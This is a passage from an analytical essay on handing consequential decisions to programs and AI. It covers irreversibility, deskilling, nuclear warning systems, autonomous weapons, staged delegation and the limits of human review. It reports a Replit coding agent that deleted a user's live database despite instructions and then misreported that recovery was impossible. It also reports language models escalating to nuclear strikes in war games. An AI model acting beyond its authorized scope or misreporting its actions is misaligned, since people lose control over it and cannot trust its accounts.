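The office also has to learn something while it waits. The OECD treats the opportunity to learn more as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the chance that the year will settle the question is only r, waiting is worth 14r + 2(1 − r), which is more than 7 only if r is above about 0.42. An office that postpones its decision without arranging to study anything will probably gain nothing.

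The office may learn very little unless it uses the program. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed that information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, uses the example of releasing genetically modified organisms to show that the case for waiting can disappear when the information comes only from an irreversible commitment.

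A small trial avoids most of this difficulty. Suppose the office would learn nothing by waiting, so waiting is worth 2, but delegating 5% of the cases would show how the rest would turn out. Even if the office could never take back that 5%, it would gain 0.25 at once, another 0.1 later on average, and 13.3 from delegating the other 95% only if the results were good. The total is 13.65, nearly as much as the 14 it would gain if it could learn the same thing just by waiting. This works only if the 5% resemble the rest, the harm appears within the year, and the office acts on what it finds. Australia ran pilots of Robodebt in 2015 and went ahead although most people never made contact.

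The original proofs covered all-or-nothing choices, or benefits that rise in proportion to the commitment. Later economists found conditions under which the prospect of learning might favour committing more now. *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) argues that several of these exceptions disappear on closer inspection and that the rest are probably unimportant in practice.

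### Outcomes, authority and skill

Weizenbaum wanted scientists to renounce applications with irreversible side effects. A decision delegated to a computer can be irreversible in several ways. A single outcome may be permanent, as when a driverless car kills someone. The transfer of authority may be hard to reverse even if each outcome is easy to correct. For example, an office may be able to repay a claimant within a week but unable to drop its program because it has signed a ten-year contract. Finally, the people who would take over from the computer may have lost the skill to make the decision well.

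An organization may be able to stop using a system without being able to undo the harm the system has done. Cruise's car probably did lasting harm to the pedestrian it dragged, but the company took its driverless cars off the road within weeks. The opposite case is easier to overlook, because an office that can correct every individual mistake may assume that it can also stop using the system.

Withdrawing a program is usually possible but involves some loss. If that loss is k in the example, delegating now is worth 19 − 0.3k, which is better than waiting as long as k is below about 16.7. But k tends to rise as experienced staff leave and those who remain get out of practice. A decision that was reversible in its first year can therefore become practically irreversible by its tenth, even if nobody chose to make it so.

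### Whether people lose the skill

The best evidence on skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some programs mark suspicious spots on the screen. Across 20 randomized trials, using such programs raised the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors who regularly used such a program performed without it.

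Four Polish centres introduced the program in late 2021, then switched it on or off according to the date of the examination. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found an adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The confidence interval for the fall runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the link between the program's introduction and lower detection remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

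The comparison was not randomized, so other changes that winter could explain some of the fall. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against blaming AI alone. The doctors also seem to have been busier, since there were 795 examinations before they had the program and 1,382 after, including those that used it. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, so the doctors may have missed mainly the less dangerous growths. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind of loss.

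A Norwegian trial had a more reassuring result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using an AI program. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the program | After its removal |
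|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The program helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's results changed significantly between the first period and the last. But three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations each in the last period, so the trial could have missed a modest decline.

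The two studies are compatible. The Polish doctors were still using the program on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may wear off. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing from the program, so they may never have relied on it. If the Polish result is right, a trial that alternates aided and unaided work could exaggerate how much a program improves accuracy, because regular use of the program would make the unaided work worse.

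Neither study examined people who had stopped doing the work for years or had never learned it. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their examinations without the program after it was introduced. A benefits office that delegates every fraud decision would give its staff no such practice. It could instead assign a random 5% of claims to officials who decide them without seeing the program's answer. If the program is better, some of those claimants would get worse decisions, but the office would keep people who can do the work and could keep comparing their decisions with the program's.

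### Nuclear launch

Launching nuclear weapons is the extreme case of an irreversible decision, and computers have given false warnings of attack. On 9 November 1979, a training scenario got into the live warning system at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, and screens showed a large Soviet missile attack. Fighter planes took off and bomber crews prepared for war. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

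On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile, then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He thought the United States was unlikely to start a war with only five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Sunlight reflected from high clouds had caused the alarm. Petrov had no authority to launch anything, and his superiors might have doubted an attack report too, so it is an exaggeration to say that he alone prevented a war.

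On both occasions people used knowledge that the warning didn't contain. Programmers could have put some of it into a rule, such as a requirement that radar confirm what satellites report, so the incidents don't prove that only a person can recognize a false alarm. But they show that designers had failed to anticipate two false alarms within four years, and an automatic launch system would have depended on their anticipating both. Human operators also make mistakes, and two famous successes don't establish how often they would succeed.

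Automation is even less attractive because real attacks are rare. Suppose the chance of an attack is one in a thousand each year, and a warning system detects every attack but gives one false alarm every five years. Over a thousand years, there would be about 200 false alarms and one true one, so only about 0.5% of alarms would be true. Even if the system gave a false alarm only once a century, ten out of eleven alarms would be false.

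The best argument for automating a nuclear response is that it could deter an attack. Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* (2019) that new weapons leave an American president too little time to respond, and that the country should consider an automated system. A threat that nobody can call off may deter an enemy who hopes to kill or paralyse the leaders first. Irreversibility would then be a benefit, which Arrow and Fisher's model leaves out because a forest, unlike an enemy, does not react to what planners intend. But a country can also deter an attack by having weapons that would survive it, such as missiles on submarines, which let its leaders wait until they know whether a warning is real.

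In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is valuable because both governments accepted the principle, but it is not a treaty and nobody can verify compliance. Both governments can also still use AI in warning systems and to advise leaders. A president with a few minutes to act on a program's recommendation would formally be in control but might have no other information to go on.

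In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera and colleagues had five language models play the leaders of eight fictional countries. All five showed some escalation that was hard to predict, and in rare cases a model chose a nuclear strike. In *Human vs. Machine* (2024), Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but differed on particular actions. Telling the models that the players were pacifists or aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference to the models' choices.

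In Kenneth Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google played 21 games against each other as leaders of nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, though all-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose to give in. One model was restrained in open-ended games but much more aggressive when it faced a deadline.

These results are poor predictors of how a model would act in a real crisis. A model may be following the usual plot of fiction about nuclear crises, and 21 games is a small sample. The designers choose which actions are available and how the game ends, and the effect of the deadline shows how much those choices matter. Human players in war games also face no real losses. But someone proposing to rely on a model in a crisis would need evidence that it stays restrained under many different conditions,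 and these studies suggest that it does not.

### Autonomous weapons

Armed forces already let computers fire some conventional weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, defines autonomous weapons as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing rather than human input. By that definition, some ships have had autonomous weapons for decades, because a sailor could not react fast enough to shoot down an incoming missile.

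Supporters argue that speed now matters elsewhere too. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links between drones and their pilots, so a drone that can finish its attack alone has an advantage. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that robots might obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because a robot feels no fear or desire for revenge and can hold its fire when it has no life of its own to protect.

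Critics fear that autonomous weapons could lead to unlawful killings, indiscriminate attacks and biased targeting, and they doubt that anyone would be held accountable for the deaths. The International Committee of the Red Cross says these weapons can be unpredictable, unlike a bullet, whose path is known. It also says people should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines, an objection that would remain even if the weapons performed better.

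Arkin's claim is about competence, and supporting it would require something like Waymo's crash record. No such record is public for autonomous weapons, and one would be much harder to collect, since an enemy tries to deceive the weapon and nobody may be able to count the civilians it kills. Even if autonomous weapons did better than soldiers on average, a software fault could affect thousands of them on the same day. A car company can order its fleet off the road, but jamming that cuts a drone off from its pilot may also block an order to stop.

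Both sides of the debate over autonomous weapons can appeal to irreversibility. Human Rights Watch and its partners want rules before the weapons become entrenched, with armies reorganized around them and rivals copying them. Governments that oppose a ban can reply that restraint puts them at a disadvantage if an enemy does not share it, just as waiting is the worse choice when the immediate gain is large enough. A treaty that bound all the major powers would reduce that disadvantage, but they have not agreed to one.

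The latest attempt to start negotiations on binding rules for autonomous weapons ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026, at a conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed the negotiations. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. They agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without promising that it would be binding, according to WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*.

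Russia's procedural objections led to the cancellation of some formal sessions, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Ukraine has an obvious military use for autonomous weapons, but it was among the states that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement, while Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate". The campaigners' description seems more accurate, since Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026. InfoCom reports that some observers and former military officials now say states should be prepared to consider a process outside the UN framework. Governments took that route to ban landmines in 1997. It produced a strong treaty, but the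 United States, Russia and China never joined it.

### Delegating in stages

Most offices have more control than diplomats over how they hand authority to a computer. An office can delay the effect of a decision, so that a claimant has two weeks to object before the money stops. It can also limit how many payments the program may suspend. If the limit is 50 a day and officials notice a fault within five working days, no more than 250 people will lose money because of the fault. For an office worried about correlated errors, such a cap should be more useful than a low average error rate.

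Another method is to extend the program's authority in stages, as Utah is doing with prescriptions. In December 2025 the state began a pilot with the company Doctronic, whose program renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for chronic conditions such as hypertension, diabetes and depression, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The program checks a patient's prescription history and answers to clinical questions, then either sends the renewal to a pharmacy or refers the patient to a human clinician. A 2024 law made the pilot possible by letting the state suspend certain licensing rules for experiments (HLTH, 2026).

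The Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the program to renew only drugs that a licensed clinician has already prescribed, for 30, 60 or 90 days. Renewals are a sensible place to start because the clinician has already made the harder decision, and a short supply limits how long a mistake can last. Refusing to delegate can also do harm, because patients who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine.

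At first, a physician must approve each renewal. After 250, the program can prescribe without approval, and reviewers check a random sample of about 10%, followed later by occasional audits. Sources disagree about what the 250 refers to. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* says it means the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, while Stanford Law School says it means the first 250 patients. The difference matters because a program that handles blood pressure drugs well could still have a fault with antidepressants.

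Checking even 250 renewals in each class would reveal only fairly common mistakes. If the program makes a dangerous mistake once in every 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that 250 checks will find none. Over the next 10,000 renewals it would make about 10 such mistakes, and a 10% sample would include about one of them. Checking renewals afterwards also does more to protect later patients than the patient who has already received the wrong drug.

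Fortune (2026) reported that physician groups objected to the pilot and described the program as prescribing without a doctor's oversight. The state says the program operates with physician oversight. Each description fits a different stage of the pilot, because the program first acts after approval and later acts alone.

The stages keep the decision reversible only if poor results can stop the program from advancing. Doctronic must give the state monthly reports on its use and on the refills it approves. Before reading them, the state could announce how many serious mistakes would send the program back to the previous stage. Without such a rule, officials who have publicly supported the pilot will be tempted to explain away poor results, and the stages will only delay an inevitable handover.

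### Steps that nobody delegated

Stages and limits depend on a program doing only what people have authorized. An AI agent chooses many of its own steps and may take one that nobody authorized. In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with a Replit coding agent. He had told the agent to make no further changes, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than a thousand companies. The agent also wrongly reported that he could not restore the data. He did restore it, and Replit later separated its customers' test data from their live data.

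The problem persists in newer models. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that in September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests. OpenAI can still release the model later if it fixes this, but if it had released the model first, it could not have undone what the model's agents had already done on customers' computers.

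Telling an agent not to do something does not reliably stop it. A benefits office that wants an agent to read claims but not suspend payments should give it an account without permission to suspend them, and should keep backups that the agent cannot reach. When a task requires the power to make changes, the office can require an official to approve irreversible steps, such as permanently deleting a file, before the agent takes them. Someone must work out in advance which steps are irreversible, including ones that look harmless, such as sending a letter that accuses a claimant of fraud.

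## Whether a human reviewer catches the errors

Many offices offer human review as their main safeguard, meaning that a person checks a program's decisions before or after they take effect. This protects claimants only if the reviewer can tell which decisions are wrong. In studies, reviewers have often done this poorly, though a few arrangements have worked well.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer needs information that the program lacks, such as a letter from the claimant's doctor. If she sees only the file the program processed, she will probably combine the same facts less consistently than it does, as the people in Dawes's comparisons did. She also needs time. An office that allows 100 hours to check 670 flagged claims gives her about nine minutes for each, which is enough to read a file but not to wait for an employer to call back. Finally, she needs the authority to overrule the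 program without being penalized for it.

Even with all of this, the official can't help unless she is good at telling when the program is wrong. Of the 670 flagged claims in the earlier example, 180 were fraudulent and 490 were honest. Suppose the office stops payment on every claim an official does not clear.

| What the official does | Honest payments stopped | Frauds stopped | Share of stops that are right |
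|---|---|---|---|
| Approves every stop | 490 | 180 | 26.9% |
| Clears 80% of the flagged claims at random | 98 | 36 | 26.9% |
| Clears 80% of the honest claims and 20% of the frauds | 98 | 144 | 59.5% |

The official who clears claims at random overrules the program 536 times, but the people whose payments she stops are no more likely to be frauds than everyone the program flagged. The office could have got the same result without her by stopping a random fifth of the flagged payments. The skilled official overrules the program only 428 times, so a manager who judged reviewers by how often they disagree with the program would rank her below the random one. Even the skilled official's stops are right only 59.5% of the time, which is too low if a wrongful stop is four times as bad as a missed fraud.

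Reviewing gets harder as programs improve. If a decision has only two possible answers and both errors are equally bad, overruling the program reduces harm only when the program is wrong in more than half of the cases the reviewer overrules. If the program is wrong in 10% of all cases, she has to find cases where it errs more than five times as often as usual. If it is wrong in 2%, she has to find cases where it errs more than 25 times as often. The task is easier when she checks only for the more harmful kind of error. At the earlier threshold of an 80% chance of fraud, she should clear anyone who is more than 20% likely to be honest, so her review can reduce harm even if most of the people she clears committed fraud.

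### Accepting too much and rejecting too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with less scrutiny than it deserves. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on this bias and on complacency, the related tendency to monitor a machine less closely than one should. They found that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the machine for a person's attention. People using an imperfect aid overlook problems that it misses and follow its advice when it is wrong. Both experts and beginners make these errors, and simple practice or instructions do not prevent them.

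Many of the experiments used simulated cockpits and control rooms, where an operator watches several instruments at once. A benefits official works more slowly, but she usually has other claims waiting, so her office has the conditions for complacency too.

Laziness only partly explains why reviewers miss a computer's errors. Alberdi (2009) argues that how people use a computer's help depends on the case, their skill and the computer's design, and that complicated reasoning under uncertainty can produce errors that look like complacency. If a radiologist's program marks most tumours, an unmarked area is less likely to contain one. It is therefore reasonable for her to spend less time there, but doing so makes her more likely to miss the tumours that the program missed.

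People can also make the opposite mistake and reject a formula that is more accurate than a person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had participants choose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical formula or of a person. Those who had first watched the formula make forecasts, including errors, were less confident in it and less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the person. People lost confidence in the formula faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake. The Ann Arbor hospital seems to have reacted this way when it gave up its diagnostic formula because of a few obvious errors.

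*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people often prefer a computer's judgment to a person's, and it describes earlier results that point both ways. For example, people relied on friends more than on recommender systems for books, films and jokes, where taste matters more than calculation. The findings can be reconciled if people tend to trust a formula until they see it fail. A reviewer would then accept too many of the program's decisions after months without seeing an error, and reject too many after a scandal. Her decision would depend too little, in both periods, on whether the program is right about the claim in front of her.

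Dietvorst reports in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people are more willing to use an imperfect formula if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. An office could therefore let its staff move a score by a few points instead of replacing it. Capping adjustments limits the damage a bad one can do, but it also limits how much a reviewer can correct when the program is badly wrong.

### People and AI together

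Since people can err in both directions, adding a person to a program may or may not help on balance. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from more than 100 experiments. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The combination did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to take advice on it.

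Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In October 2026 the same researchers reported a second analysis, restricted to generative AI. AI agents did nearly all of the searching and reading for *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier review. The pattern was the same:

| Comparison, in standard deviations | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
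|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | 0.64 better | 0.53 better |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | 0.23 worse | 0.35 worse |

If scores follow a bell curve, the last figure means that the average combined score would fall at about the 36th percentile of the scores that the better of the two achieved alone. An office that compared its officials with and without a language model would see a clear improvement. It would have to test the model alone to discover that the model might have done better without the officials. Few researchers run that test, and only 171 of the 1,955 results come from experiments that did. Goh and colleagues' study of treatment decisions is an exception because it tested GPT-4 both alone and with physicians.

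The averages are a weak guide to any particular office because results varied widely between experiments, which measured anything from speed to creative quality. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process, and they warn that models from different companies may make similar mistakes in reading papers. Averages can also hide the value of a reviewer who slightly lowers accuracy on ordinary claims but reliably catches the rare decision that would ruin somebody. An office would need evidence that its reviewer does this.

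The 2026 analysis also found better results when people and AI divided the work, for instance by handling different parts of a task, and that people gained more from AI that explained its output. These findings are exploratory, since the experiments with divided work may have differed from the rest in other ways.

### Judges who overrule bail recommendations

Judges in many American bail courts receive a program's recommendation and may ignore it, so these courts provide evidence from real decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, examines what happens when judges ignore the recommendation, using records from one American city that begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*. As in the New York bail study, the researchers could not observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if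 released, so they developed statistical methods to account for this.

Ninety percent of the judges did worse when they overruled the program than it would have done. Most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% of judges improved on the program in both accuracy and fairness. The study offers suggestive evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information the program lacked and reacted less strongly to striking events.

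Here too, judges may have had reasons that the study does not count, but that would have to be true of a great many overrides to justify the average judge's record. The 10% also matter, because they show that people can improve decisions. A court that abolished overrides would prevent the other judges' mistakes but would also lose these corrections.

Judges also respond to recommendations for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Albright, an economist, compared bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with similar cases in which they did not. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40% in marginal cases. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, notes that this happened even though the predictions of risk had not changed, so the judges had learned nothing new about the defendants. Albright suggests that a recommendation makes a mistake less damaging to the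 judge, because she can say she followed the official advice if someone she releases commits a crime.

Public scrutiny does not necessarily make judges use algorithmic advice better. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova and colleagues, 2024) found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal soon after. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed. These judges seem to be guarding against the error voters would notice, since voters are unlikely to punish a judge for jailing someone needlessly.

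### Dividing the work in breast screening

The Swedish MASAI trial gives the best evidence that people and a program can share consequential work safely. In ordinary breast screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In MASAI, a program scored each woman's risk and used the score to decide whether one radiologist or two would read her images (Lund University, 2026). It also marked suspicious areas for them. As in Chow's rule, people gave more attention to the cases where another opinion was most likely to matter, but in MASAI at least one radiologist looked at every case.

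The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this arrangement or to the usual double reading. ICT&Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026) summarizes earlier results, in which radiologists under this arrangement did 44% less reading and detected 29% more cancers.

More detection isn't always better, since screening can find growths that would never have harmed anyone. So the trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the result in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

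| | With the program | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening caught | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The interval cancer rates come from HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026), and the two percentages come from epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading* (2026). A press release in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* describes the first row as a 12% reduction in later diagnoses. That claim is too strong, because with about 53,000 women in each group, the rates correspond to roughly 82 and 93 interval cancers, a difference that chance could easily produce. The trial was designed to show that the new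 arrangement is not appreciably worse than the old one. It did show that, and the new arrangement took far less work.

We can also infer from the figures that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the program and 5.0 without it. Screening with the program therefore caught 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but there were only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and others might never have caused trouble. Longer follow-up could show how much the women benefited from earlier diagnosis.

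No group in the MASAI trial had its mammograms read by the program alone. The trial therefore shows that one or two radiologists with the program can replace two without it, but not how much the radiologists added to what the program would have achieved alone. It also took place in a single country. AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* describes it as the only randomized trial of AI-supported mammography to have reported results.

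The radiologists in MASAI had three advantages over an official who approves benefit stops. They looked at the images themselves, so they had evidence beyond a score. The program changed how much attention each woman received but didn't determine the radiologist's answer. Two years later, the researchers could find out which cancers everyone had missed.

### nH Predict and nursing-home care

The dispute over nH Predict concerns a program that insurers used to forecast patients' recovery, while doctors formally made the decisions. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of STAT, an American health news outlet, investigated it in 2023, in a series that The Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist* page reproduces. The insurers provide public health coverage, mainly to older Americans, through Medicare Advantage. NaviHealth, the company behind nH Predict, manages nursing-home care for several of them. nH Predict compares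 a patient with records of six million others and estimates how long she will need to stay.

The 16.6-day forecast mentioned earlier was for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. Her insurer, Security Health Plan, stopped paying on the 17th day, when she could not dress herself, go to the bathroom or push a walker without help. Two days before the denial, a NaviHealth medical director had cited the forecast in asserting that she no longer qualified for coverage. The director was a doctor and had access to more than the program's number. More than a year later, after Walter had spent her life savings, a federal judge called the insurer's decision "at best, speculative" and found that the insurer owed her for over three weeks of treatment.

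UnitedHealth Group bought NaviHealth in 2020. According to internal documents that STAT obtained, the company told its case managers in 2022 to keep patients' stays within 3% of the days the program projected, and in 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The target applied to all of a case manager's patients together, so if the program projected 100 days for ten patients, they had at most one extra day to share, plus any days freed by patients who left early.

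Former employees told STAT that they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. One of them, Amber Lynch, said the company fired her for missing performance goals, including this one, and for late paperwork. UnitedHealth replied that the target was one of several measures and that the company did not apply it to any individual patient's care. Even so, case managers could hurt their own records by requesting more days for a patient, but not by agreeing with the program.

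In *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), UnitedHealth Group states that case managers may approve coverage but never deny it, and that only physicians issue denials, judging each patient by Medicare's criteria and "without relying on nH Predict". It says NaviHealth employs about 2,000 of these case managers, whom it calls care coordinators, and 122 physician medical directors. Requiring a doctor for denials but not for approvals is sensible, since it adds a check on the decision that can hurt the patient.

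STAT's reporting suggests this check was weak in practice. In 2021, staff complained that physicians were cutting off patients who still needed intravenous antibiotics. A supervisor told them that one physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". The company said it was unaware of these complaints and that it trains its physicians to read the whole file.

Even by UnitedHealth's account, nH Predict has some influence, because case managers use it to help set the dates when they review a patient and either extend the stay or refer the case to a physician. A physician who never saw the forecast would still consider a denial around a date the program helped set. A patient who recovers more slowly than average would be considered for denial sooner than her condition warrants.

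The families of several patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023. Their complaint derives its often-cited 90% error rate for nH Predict from the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and it says only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands*, from the critical newsletter HEALTH CARE un-covered. Out of 100,000 denials, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody has checked the other 99,800, so the true share of wrongful denials could arithmetically be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but so are patients whose relatives have the energy to help.

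In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but he let the claims based on the insurance contract continue. UnitedHealth had told its members that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the question is whether it kept that promise. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), issued by a magistrate judge, required the company to hand over documents about the program's purpose, including whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and about how the company evaluated and paid the staff who used it. The order leaves open whether the company used nH Predict to decide coverage. It also mentions a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using NaviHealth and the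 program in 2019. The increase is suspicious, but it does not establish that the new denials were wrong or that the program caused them.

The parties were still gathering evidence in September 2026, when the court moved the deadline for the families' expert reports to 14 October, according to its *Minute Entry* (2026). The court had not yet decided whether the families may sue on behalf of all affected patients.

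### Reviewers as cover for bad systems

Ben Green thinks requiring human review can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and found that they rely on people to do things the evidence suggests they can't do reliably, such as judging a program's output and overruling only its mistakes. The requirement then legitimizes flawed programs, because an agency criticized for using an inaccurate one can answer that an official always has the last word, and never has to show that the program is good enough to use.

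In the Minnesota case, the surviving claims concern who made the decisions, so the magistrate judge found that the program's data, rules and source code were not relevant, and UnitedHealth does not have to produce them. The court could decide that physicians made every denial, and the accuracy of the program's forecasts could remain unknown.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person overseeing an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which is built to crush in a collision to protect the driver. That person protects the system and its makers by taking the blame when the system fails. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots made serious errors. But automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand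 in such conditions, and then returned control to them just when those conditions arose.

Albright's explanation of the bail results, in which the program shields the person from blame, seems to contradict Elish, but they can both be right because the blame depends on what the reviewer did. A judge who overrules a recommendation takes sole responsibility for a bad outcome, which she would have shared if she had followed it. An official who approves a stop without reading the file is also fairly safe until the program causes a scandal, when her signature on hundreds of decisions makes her easy to accuse. So on most days it is safer for her to agree with the program, whatever the file contains.

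Despite his criticism, Green does not want programs to run without people. Before an agency starts using a program, he wants it to justify using one at all and to produce evidence that its proposed form of review works, with the public able to examine both. If the review requirement were dropped instead, an agency might keep the program and dismiss the reviewers, leaving its decisions as unchecked as Michigan's fraud accusations were.

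### Designing and testing review

Defenders of human review can reply that most of the failures come from bad arrangements, which an office can change. MASAI and research on complacency both support them. According to *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation*, experiments have shown that occasionally returning control to the operator can prevent the decline in monitoring. A benefits office could do this with the random 5% of claims that, to keep up their skills, its officials decide unaided.

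An office can also test whether its reviewers catch errors. Airports run a similar test by inserting pictures of weapons into the X-ray images that security staff examine. The benefits office could mix 50 flagged claims that it has already investigated and knows to be honest into the usual work. An official who clears 30 of them catches about 60% of wrongly flagged claims, give or take 14 percentage points. The office would also have to include claims it knows to be fraudulent, since otherwise an official who clears everything would get a perfect score.

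Planted claims contain only the kinds of mistake that somebody has already thought of. Officials who had learned to spot missing payslips might still have approved every debt that Robodebt raised by averaging income. To find unfamiliar mistakes, the office would again need to investigate a random sample of ordinary claims.

The bail results suggest giving the power to overrule only to people who use it well, but an office could easily pick the wrong people. Suppose 20 officials each overrule the program 20 times and all of them are guessing, with an even chance of being right. The luckiest will typically be right about 14 times and look like an expert. Before relying on her, the office would have to check whether she did as well the next 20 times she overruled the program.

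A full test would compare the program alone, the officials alone and the two together on the same kind of claims, as Vaccaro and colleagues recommend. If the officials add nothing, the agency could have them investigate complaints instead of approving decisions to stop payments, since they can telephone claimants and get information the program lacks. That would still leave out people who never complain. An insurer could re-examine 500 randomly chosen unappealed denials to estimate what share were wrong, which the reversal rate on appeal doesn't measure.

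## Who answers for the decision, and what the law reserves for people

Someone who loses her income because of a program's mistake may want compensation, or at least somebody to hold responsible. "One cannot sue a computer," Moor wrote in 1979. He concluded that people remain responsible, but feared that economic pressure would stop them from asking his two questions about competence and values. Even if a parliament let people sue computers, as they can sue companies, somebody else would have to pay, because a computer owns nothing.

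### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that nobody can fairly be blamed for what some machines do. He reasoned that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer passes control to the user through the operating manual, which describes what the machine will do. A man who burns down his house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

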